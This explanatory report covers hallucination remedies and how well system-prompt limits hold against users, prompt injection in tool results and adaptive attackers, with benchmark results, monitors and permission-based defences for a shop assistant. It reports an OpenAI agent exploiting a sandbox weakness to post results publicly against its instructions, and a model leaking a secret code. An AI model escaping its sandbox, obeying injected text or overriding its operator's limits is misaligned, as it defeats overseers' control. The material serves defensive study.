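Another way to reduce guessing is to change the material in the prompt. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) at Trane Technologies compared five methods that change this material or reorganise the task. Their tasks included diagnosing faults in heating and cooling equipment. They ran each method 100 times on a single fixed request, using a GPT-5 chat model at a temperature of 0.7. The same model, at a temperature of zero, judged whether each result was better or worse than an ordinary reply.

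| Method | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request until two successive replies are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts first, then write from those facts alone | 34 | 25 | 41 |
| Split the task among four separate calls | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add explanations to the equipment data | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Put a glossary of technical abbreviations in the system prompt | 77 | 22 | 1 |

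The most successful method supplied facts the model would otherwise have had to guess. The original data gave only a code and a reading for each component, such as 100 for a valve. The expanded version also gave the component's type, its normal range and the effects of a fault. For the nine components in the test, this added about 800 tokens to the prompt.

Writing from extracted facts did more harm than good. The extraction step often dropped requirements from the original request, such as security work or documentation, so the final text omitted them. When Freeman and colleagues supplied the original request again at the writing step, 8 of 10 results were better than the ordinary reply. Ten runs are too few to estimate the gain precisely, but the dropped requirements suggest that condensing a policy before giving it to a model is risky.

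The judge considered clarity and directness as well as accuracy, so these figures don't measure how many hallucinations each method prevented. It may also have preferred longer replies or ones in its own style. A person who reviewed 20 results from the expanded-data method agreed that they were more useful, but found the judge too tolerant of wordiness. With one request per method, even 100 wins out of 100 show only that the method worked consistently on that request.

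Freeman and colleagues left temperature off their list of remedies. They argue that a lower temperature makes replies more repeatable but can't correct errors that come from missing, outdated or wrong information in the model. They are right about errors the model already rates as the most likely answer, but a low temperature does reduce errors that come from randomly drawing a less likely one.

### When documents help more

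Supplying a document helps more than an instruction when an answer exists but the model doesn't have it. If a policy doesn't cover return postage, an instruction to abstain can at best get the assistant to say so. If the developer adds "Customers pay for return postage" to the policy, the assistant can answer the question without making a false promise.

Models still make errors when they are given the source text. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, studied summaries of medical consultations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives their main results, from 12,999 sentences that clinicians checked. The hallucination rate was 1.47 per cent, and 44 per cent of the hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care. If errors were independent, a 20-sentence note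 would have about a 26 per cent chance of containing a hallucination. The omission rate was 3.45 per cent, and an instruction to use only the source does nothing to prevent omissions.

Software that searches for documents automatically may not find the right one. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* reports that adding search results reduced hallucination but did not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model trained to guess may still guess when a search finds nothing useful. The developer therefore needs an instruction to abstain as well as a search tool. Search also does little to prevent calculation errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word.

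### When checks help more

Checking the output works better than an instruction when software can compare a claim with a reliable record. The shop's software could block any reply that gives a different number of days than the policy does. This check works whether or not the model followed its instructions. The résumé experiment removed most of the errors by combining written rules with checks of this kind. In medicine, where a simple comparison is often impossible, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* calls for safeguards that check claims before a system presents them as fact.

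A developer can use a second model to check claims that simple code can't, but it will sometimes block correct replies. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 replies are false, and the checker catches 90 per cent of these but also blocks 2 per cent of the correct ones. It stops 18 false replies and about 20 correct ones. At the shop's costs, that prevents £90 of losses from false promises but loses about £20 worth of useful answers. If false replies were ten times rarer, the same checker would save £9 and still lose about £20, so the shop would do better without it.

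## Do limits in the system prompt hold when a user or an attacker pushes against them?

Models follow the system prompt in most conflicts with a user, but they are worse at ignoring instructions hidden in documents or tool results. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found average success rates of 84.6 per cent in conflicts with users and 69.6 per cent in conflicts with tool results. Better training and firmer wording raise these rates, but neither guarantees that a model will follow a rule. Anything that must never happen, such as an unauthorised refund, needs a control outside the model.

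### The instruction hierarchy

The instruction hierarchy is a ranking that determines which instruction a model should follow when two of them conflict. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, put the system prompt first, followed by the user's message, the earlier conversation and the results of tools. A lower-ranked instruction still counts if it conflicts with nothing above it. For the shoe shop's assistant, the ranking could work like this:

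| Source | Instruction | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Pass every refund request to a colleague | Follow it |
| Customer | Answer in Spanish | Follow it |
| Customer | Approve my refund now | Pass the request to a colleague |
| A product review the assistant is summarising | Recommend another shop | Ignore it |

The instruction in the review is a prompt injection, an adversarial input written to look like an instruction. Unlike the customer's demand, it may come from someone who never uses the chat window, and the customer who asked for the summary may not know it exists.

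In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) based their proposal on computer operating systems, which give trusted code control of the machine and restrict other programs. They argued that language models treated every instruction like trusted code, even when it came from a stranger. They proposed training models to defer to the higher-ranked source.

The training relies on examples of conflicting instructions. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples with three levels of priority, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). The model first learned to imitate good replies and then received rewards for replies that people preferred. The 2026 paper's own method extends the ranking to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily than minor ones.

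Later methods differ mainly in how they produce the examples and decide which reply is right. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) uses pairs of text-processing instructions that a short program can carry out. For example, the system prompt might ask for a sentence in capitals while the user asks for the same sentence backwards. One program produces the reply to reward and another produces the reply to discourage, so nobody has to judge the replies.

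*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why such training is difficult. A model may break a rule because it is unable to follow it, rather than because it gave another instruction priority. Some conflicts are also subtle. For example, a customer who asks whether the shop ever makes exceptions to its refund policy hasn't asked for one. Models can also learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever two instructions look different, which would make the assistant reject the harmless request for Spanish.

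### Why training produces a tendency

The model reads the developer's rules and the user's text as tokens in the same calculation. A central part of that calculation is attention, which combines information from earlier tokens:

`output = sum_t a_t × v_t`

Here v_t is the information that token t contributes, and a_t is the weight it receives. The weights sum to one, so more weight on the user's text leaves less for everything else. A model repeats this step many times with different weights. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which a model obeyed the user instead of the system prompt. They found that the weights concentrated on the user's conflicting instruction, especially in the later stages of the calculation.

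Suppose that a customer demands a refund and only two openings are in contention. The shop's rule adds 6 points to the logit of the opening that passes the request to a colleague. The customer's wording adds points to the opening that grants the refund. At a temperature of 1, the softmax formula gives these results:

| Points added by the customer's wording | Chance that the rule holds |
|---|---|
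| 2 | 98.2% |
| 5 | 73.1% |
| 7 | 26.9% |

Training can increase the effect of the rule or reduce the effect of the customer's wording. But the customer chooses the wording, and the calculation doesn't limit how many points that wording can add.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a web form and a poorly written program ran them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database never runs that text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that language models have no such separation. In its view, training models to prioritise instructions and marking some text as data are attempts to add a distinction that the technology inherently lacks.

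A filter can't easily separate data from requests, because the same text can be either one depending on the task. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the assistant should only report the question. If the user wants replies, the assistant should treat the question as a request, which may conflict with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details. A filter that removed every request from incoming emails would make the assistant useless for writing replies.

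### Formatting conflicts in 2025

Ranking the system prompt above the user's message had little effect on some widely used models in early 2025. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 ordinary writing tasks with contradictory formatting rules. For example, the system prompt required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. They tested six pairs of rules on each task and swapped which rule was in the system prompt, for 1,200 test cases. They also wrote a longer, more detailed version of each case. A program checked which rule each reply satisfied.

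| Model | Followed a single rule, simple wording | Followed the system prompt's rule in conflicts, average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 16.4% |
| Qwen | 86.4% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 29.9% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 10.1% |

With the longer wording, the lowest score for a single rule was 74.8 per cent, so the models could usually follow the rules when nothing contradicted them. Larger models were not reliably better at resolving conflicts. Llama-70B did only slightly better than Llama-8B, and GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini.

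Many of the remaining replies followed neither the user's rule nor the system prompt's. For example, a reply that mixed English and French broke both an English-only rule and a French-only one. Replies seldom mentioned the contradiction. When each rule appeared in only one message, 12.0 per cent of GPT-4o's replies and 2.7 per cent of Claude's mentioned it.

Geng and colleagues also added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model it must always follow the rule. This raised GPT-4o's rate from 47.0 to 63.8 per cent with simple wording, but only from 35.8 to 40.7 per cent with the longer wording.

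These conflicts are a mild test, since a shorter blog post harms nobody. A model might reasonably let the user change a sentence count but treat a ban on revealing customers' addresses more strictly. The results are strong evidence that placing a rule in the system prompt did not by itself give it priority, but they only weakly indicate how often the same models broke safety rules.

### User conflicts and tool conflicts in newer models

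McCauley and colleagues, who work for the security company HiddenLayer, built a broader test with 2,323 conflicts and ran it five times on each configuration. In a user conflict, the user asks for something that the system prompt rules out. In a tool conflict, the user sets an ordinary task, and a tool returns material containing an instruction that nobody authorised. These are the results for some of the models:

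| Model | Resisted the user | Resisted the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

A model that resists users well may still be easy to redirect with instructions in a document. Grok 4.20 came within half a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on user conflicts but was almost 39 points behind on tool conflicts. A developer whose assistant reads web pages or emails therefore has to test it with malicious instructions in that content, as well as with hostile users.

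The models passed more than 96 per cent of comparable tests without a conflict, so the conflict caused most of the failures. Models that resisted usually still did the user's task. In a sample of 10,000 replies that had ignored a tool's instruction, a second model judged that 95.8 per cent had fully or substantially completed the task.

The type of rule also mattered, as these averages across all 32 configurations show:

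| What the rule protects | User conflicts | Tool conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | Not tested |
| The targets and values a tool may use | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Accurate and complete information | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools or actions are allowed | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| The user's original task | Not tested | 66.6% |

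The shop's instruction to discuss only orders and returns belongs to the first row and should hold fairly well. In user conflicts, a ban on all tools held only 53.2 per cent of the time, while a ban on one named tool held 89.5 per cent.

Hidden instructions changed the models' written answers more easily than their actions. On average, the models resisted 94.0 per cent of attempts to make them close other people's support tickets, but only 45.4 per cent of attempts to make them misreport information from a tool. A malicious note in the shop's order records might therefore fail to cancel an order but still cause the assistant to give a false delivery date.

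McCauley and colleagues' scores for user conflicts are much higher than those in *Control Illusion*, but the difference overstates the progress. They included firmer versions of each rule, and a refusal could pass when the rule was a prohibition. *Control Illusion* counted a reply as a success only if it followed the system prompt's formatting rule. McCauley and colleagues also used one user message per case and a fixed set of attacks, so their test doesn't measure what happens when someone keeps adapting their approach.

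### Long conversations and correct reasoning

Models tend to follow a system prompt rule less reliably as the conversation grows. Kariyappa and Suh tested models with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system prompt and a user message that conflicted with it. Violations generally became more common as the number of exchanges increased, especially for formatting rules.

They also ran a simpler test on Gemma 4 31B, with a system prompt that allowed only English and a final message that asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7 per cent of replies after one harmless exchange, and in none after eight. Yet when asked whether the message conflicted with its instructions, the same model answered with near-perfect accuracy. The rule was still available to the model in the long conversation, but it did not apply the rule while carrying out the user's request.

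Kariyappa and Suh used the reasoning that models write before an answer to find where each failure began. A model can overlook a relevant instruction, notice both instructions but choose the wrong one, or choose correctly and then write an answer that breaks the rule. When Qwen 3.6 35B broke formatting rules, it had mostly chosen the wrong instruction in short conversations and overlooked the rule in long ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the shop's request, broke safety rules, it had most often reasoned correctly before writing an answer that broke the rule.

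One of these answers revealed a secret access code that the system prompt had prohibited the model from repeating. When a user asked about the instructions, the model's reasoning included the prohibition, but its answer repeated the instructions, including the code. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge, so it can't fully explain the mistake. But the example shows that correct reasoning doesn't guarantee a compliant answer.

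The same study also reports encouraging results on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which tool results contain instructions to carry out an attacker's task. The attacks succeeded in 3.69 per cent of runs with Gemma 4 31B, 0.53 per cent with GPT-5.3 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are much lower than the averages in *IH-BENCHMARK*, partly because AgentDojo counts only attacks that complete their task, while *IH-BENCHMARK* also counts smaller effects, such as a reply in the wrong language. AgentDojo dates from 2024, so companies have had time to train newer models against similar attacks.

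### What a refusal instruction changes

A developer may want the system prompt to make a model better at recognising unsafe requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that prompts mainly changed how willing a model was to refuse. They used signal detection theory, which Cacioli had applied to temperature, and calculated two quantities:

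`d' = z(H) − z(FA)`

`c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2`

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.841) is 1 and z(0.159) is −1. A higher d' means refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more accurately. A lower criterion c means the model refuses more readily.

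Suppose that a developer tries two changes to an assistant:

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 84.1% | 15.9% | 2 | 0 |
| After the first change | 93.3% | 30.9% | 2 | −0.5 |
| After the second change | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3 | 0 |

Both changes stop the same number of unsafe requests, but the first nearly doubles the number of safe requests that the assistant refuses. A test with only unsafe requests would not measure this difference.

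Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt. The families told the model to do one of these things:

- answer directly;
- refuse unsafe requests;
- ask about unclear ones;
- rely on evidence;
- respect the instruction hierarchy;
- distrust quoted text;
- offer safe help;
- analyse a text without obeying it.

Each family had three levels of clarity with three wordings at each level, for 72 prompts in all. The requests stayed the same, so the researchers could attribute differences in a model's results to the prompts.

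They measured the size of each effect with partial eta squared:

`partial eta squared = effect variation / (effect variation + unexplained variation)`

A value of 0 means the factor explains nothing, and a value near 1 means it explains almost everything the other factors don't.

| Factor | Effect on d' | Effect on c |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
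| Clarity of the prompt | 0.014 | 0.188 |

More explicit prompts made models refuse more readily, but their effect on d', which measures how well a model tells safe requests from unsafe ones, was small enough to be due to chance. The choice of model had a much larger effect on both measures than anything the developer wrote.

The average criterion was 0.553 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.302 with prompts that favoured refusing. For a model with a d' of 2.37, about the study's average, switching from the first kind of prompt to the second would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74 to 81 per cent and refusals of safe requests from 4 to 7 per cent. This may be a good trade for a shop that receives few unsafe requests but would suffer badly from answering one.

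The evidence is weaker for the three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because of the cost, each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for each of the ten open models. Only eight of the 28 requests given to all 13 models were unsafe, so a single odd request could noticeably change the result. The main finding doesn't depend on the commercial models. With the ten open models alone, the prompt family had an effect of 0.360 on c and 0.063 on d'.

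The scoring also has problems. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the replies, and its final labels matched a human rater's on 68.6 per cent of 105 replies from the commercial models. The analysis also treated all replies that weren't refusals alike. If a prompt led a model to answer a dangerous question with harmless safety advice, d' would fall as if the model had missed the danger. The study therefore measures how models refuse, which is narrower than how well they recognise harm.

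### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker reads each reply and uses it to revise the next attempt. Kariyappa and Suh simulated one with another language model, which had up to eight attempts at each of 160 protected rules. They used it to test two defences that ask the protected model to check for conflicts:

- An input monitor checks the latest message while the model writes its reply. If it finds a conflict, the software discards the reply, adds a warning and starts again.
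- An output monitor reads the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if it breaks a rule.

The better monitor reduced GPT-5.3's violations by 86 per cent on fixed tests of formatting rules, and reduced successful attacks by 45 per cent against the adaptive attacker. The two figures come from different sets of rules, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. Developers can still expect a defence to do worse against a persistent person than on a fixed list of attacks.

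Detecting an attack often did not stop it. The input monitor had correctly warned of almost all the attacks that still succeeded. A simpler defence, which added a fixed reminder of the hierarchy after the user's message, barely helped GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable to the adaptive attacker.

The monitors also slow responses and sometimes flag harmless messages. In tests on Gemma 4 31B, the input monitor increased the typical response time by 17 per cent and the output monitor by 48 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the input monitor gave unnecessary warnings on 12.2 per cent of compatible formatting requests, compared with 0.2 per cent for Gemma.

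The NCSC advises organisations to plan for some attacks succeeding. It describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with more authority than the person who misdirects it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be fully solved the way SQL injection can be. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency recommends reducing the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

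Governments have begun to treat system prompts as something they can regulate. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, cite a US executive order and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as examples. They reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve. They warn that rules about the text of system prompts could create a "false sense of control". An inspector would still have to test an assistant to learn how it behaves, because its system prompt shows only what the developer wants it to do.

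### Leaked system prompts

A system prompt can also leak, because the model can repeat any text it reads. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, models protected confidential information in 82.0 per cent of user conflicts on average. The rate was 99.3 per cent for Gemma 4 31B and 68.5 per cent for Grok 4.20.

Repeated attempts are as much of a problem for secrets as for refusals. If a model keeps a code secret in 99 per cent of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of revealing it. The developer can't undo the leak, and the attacker can share the code with people who have never used the assistant.

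A leaked system prompt can do harm if it contains something that should stay private. The shop's returns policy is already public, so a customer who extracts it gains nothing, but a staff discount code, a database password or another customer's address could be misused. Knowing the exact wording of a rule can also help someone look for a way around it, so a developer should assume that attackers have read the prompt.

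### How far training and wording help

Training can make models follow written limits more reliably. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions while another process kept generating new attacks. Across 16 sets of tests, including attacks by people, the model's average success rate rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, which removed nearly two-thirds of its failures. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, and the model became more helpful on general safety tests, which answers the concern that such training merely teaches a model to refuse more. However, OpenAI evaluated its own model. The trained model also passed a test of prompt injection against agents almost perfectly, but that test used a fixed set of attacks.

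Telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule also helps. When McCauley and colleagues added this instruction to a plainly stated rule, models' average success in following the instructions rose from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent on direct requests to break the rule. Success fell to 85.0 per cent with a stricter version that also required a scripted refusal. Some models may have kept the original rule but failed to give the exact refusal, so the shop should test any script before relying on it.

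For tool conflicts, a detailed warning about untrusted content raised average success from 63.4 to 76.2 per cent. The gain varied widely between models. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0 to 88.9 per cent, while Nova 2 Lite rose only from 31.6 to 35.2 per cent. Average success also depended on how the attacker presented the hidden instruction, ranging from 75.4 per cent for the plainest form to 64.0 per cent for the most elaborate.

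People who control a model's internals can also make the system prompt's rule count for more in the attention calculation and the user's conflicting text count for less. Zeng and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-70B, which raised its success rate on one version of the *Control Illusion* test from 4.9 to 92.0 per cent without retraining. The method requires knowing which pieces of text conflict, which is easy in a test with two marked rules but much harder in an ordinary conversation.

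These gains matter because each prevented failure spares a customer or the shop some harm. A developer can combine a well-trained model, a firm rule and a monitor, but the combination will still fail sometimes, and it may fail more often against an attacker who searches for the remaining weak points than it did in tests.

### A limit that failed without an attacker

A model can break a limit even when nobody is trying to make it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a case, involving an internal model trained to work on tasks for a long time. OpenAI had asked it to improve the training of a small language model, a challenge with its own public instructions.

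OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public instructions for participants were to submit results to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. According to IT Brief, the model followed the public instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

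As in a prompt injection, text that the model found during its task overrode a direct instruction. But the people who wrote the challenge had no hostile intent and didn't know about OpenAI's rule. Any developer whose agent reads manuals or project guidelines can create a similar conflict by accident.

The model's persistence made the failure worse. An agent that stops at the first obstacle breaks fewer limits than one that spends an hour looking for a way past it, even if both misread their instructions in the same way. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

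The case also shows that an external control has to work as intended. Without the weakness, the sandbox would have prevented the post whichever instruction the model followed. Developers can find and repair such a flaw, but they can't list every sentence that might persuade a model.

### Permissions, secrets and checks on actions

The strongest controls limit what the model can do even when it follows the wrong instruction. Permissions do this by restricting which tools and data it can use. If a shop's assistant only needs to report the status of orders, the developer can give it a single tool that reads only the current customer's orders. No prompt can then make it cancel an order or look up a stranger's address, because it has no tool for either.

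Permissions can also change with the task. The assistant doesn't need customer records while it summarises public reviews, so the software can remove its access to them. A hidden instruction in a review could still spoil the summary, but it couldn't expose a customer's address that the assistant can't read.

Keeping secrets out of the prompt removes the need to protect them there. The database password belongs in the program that looks up orders, which takes an order number from the model and returns the result without revealing the password. The shop's software can also check whether a customer qualifies for the staff discount, so the model never needs the discount code.

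A check before an action lets ordinary code decide whether a request from the model is allowed. A simplified refund tool could look like this:

```
def request_refund(order_number, amount):
    order = find_order(order_number)

    if order.customer != logged_in_customer:
        return "Not allowed"
    if amount > order.price - order.already_refunded:
        return "Not allowed"

    return send_to_colleague(order, amount)
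```

`logged_in_customer` comes from the shop's login system, so a customer can't change it by claiming in the chat to be the owner. The model can request a refund for any order and any amount, but the code rejects requests for other people's orders or for more than the customer paid. All other requests go to a colleague. Even if an attacker persuaded the model every time, they could only send the colleague a request about their own order.

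The colleague who approves the refund should see the order record as well as the model's summary. Otherwise, an attacker who manipulates the model's output could use the summary to mislead the colleague.

Agents that write and run code need broader protection because they can take actions the developer never listed. Willison endorses advice to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict their network connections, monitor them and keep passwords and access keys out of their reach. In the incident that prompted the advice, an automatic classifier allowed Claude to start a malicious program and then blocked the command that would have stopped it. A classifier is another model that can misclassify an action, so it can't replace restrictions that ordinary software enforces.

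Such restrictions make an assistant less useful. According to The Record, the NCSC discussed a proposed defence whose author accepted that it would greatly limit what agents can do. The shop has a smaller version of this problem, since sending every refund to a colleague takes staff time. It could let the code approve refunds below £20 automatically and limit each customer to one a month. An attacker with one account could then gain less than £20 a month without a person's approval, and the shop can calculate that loss before it turns the feature on.

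Checks on actions don't control what the assistant writes. An attacker or a misunderstanding could still lead it to tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the code has rejected it. The shop can reduce the harm by having its software show each refund's status directly from the order record, in a separate part of the page.
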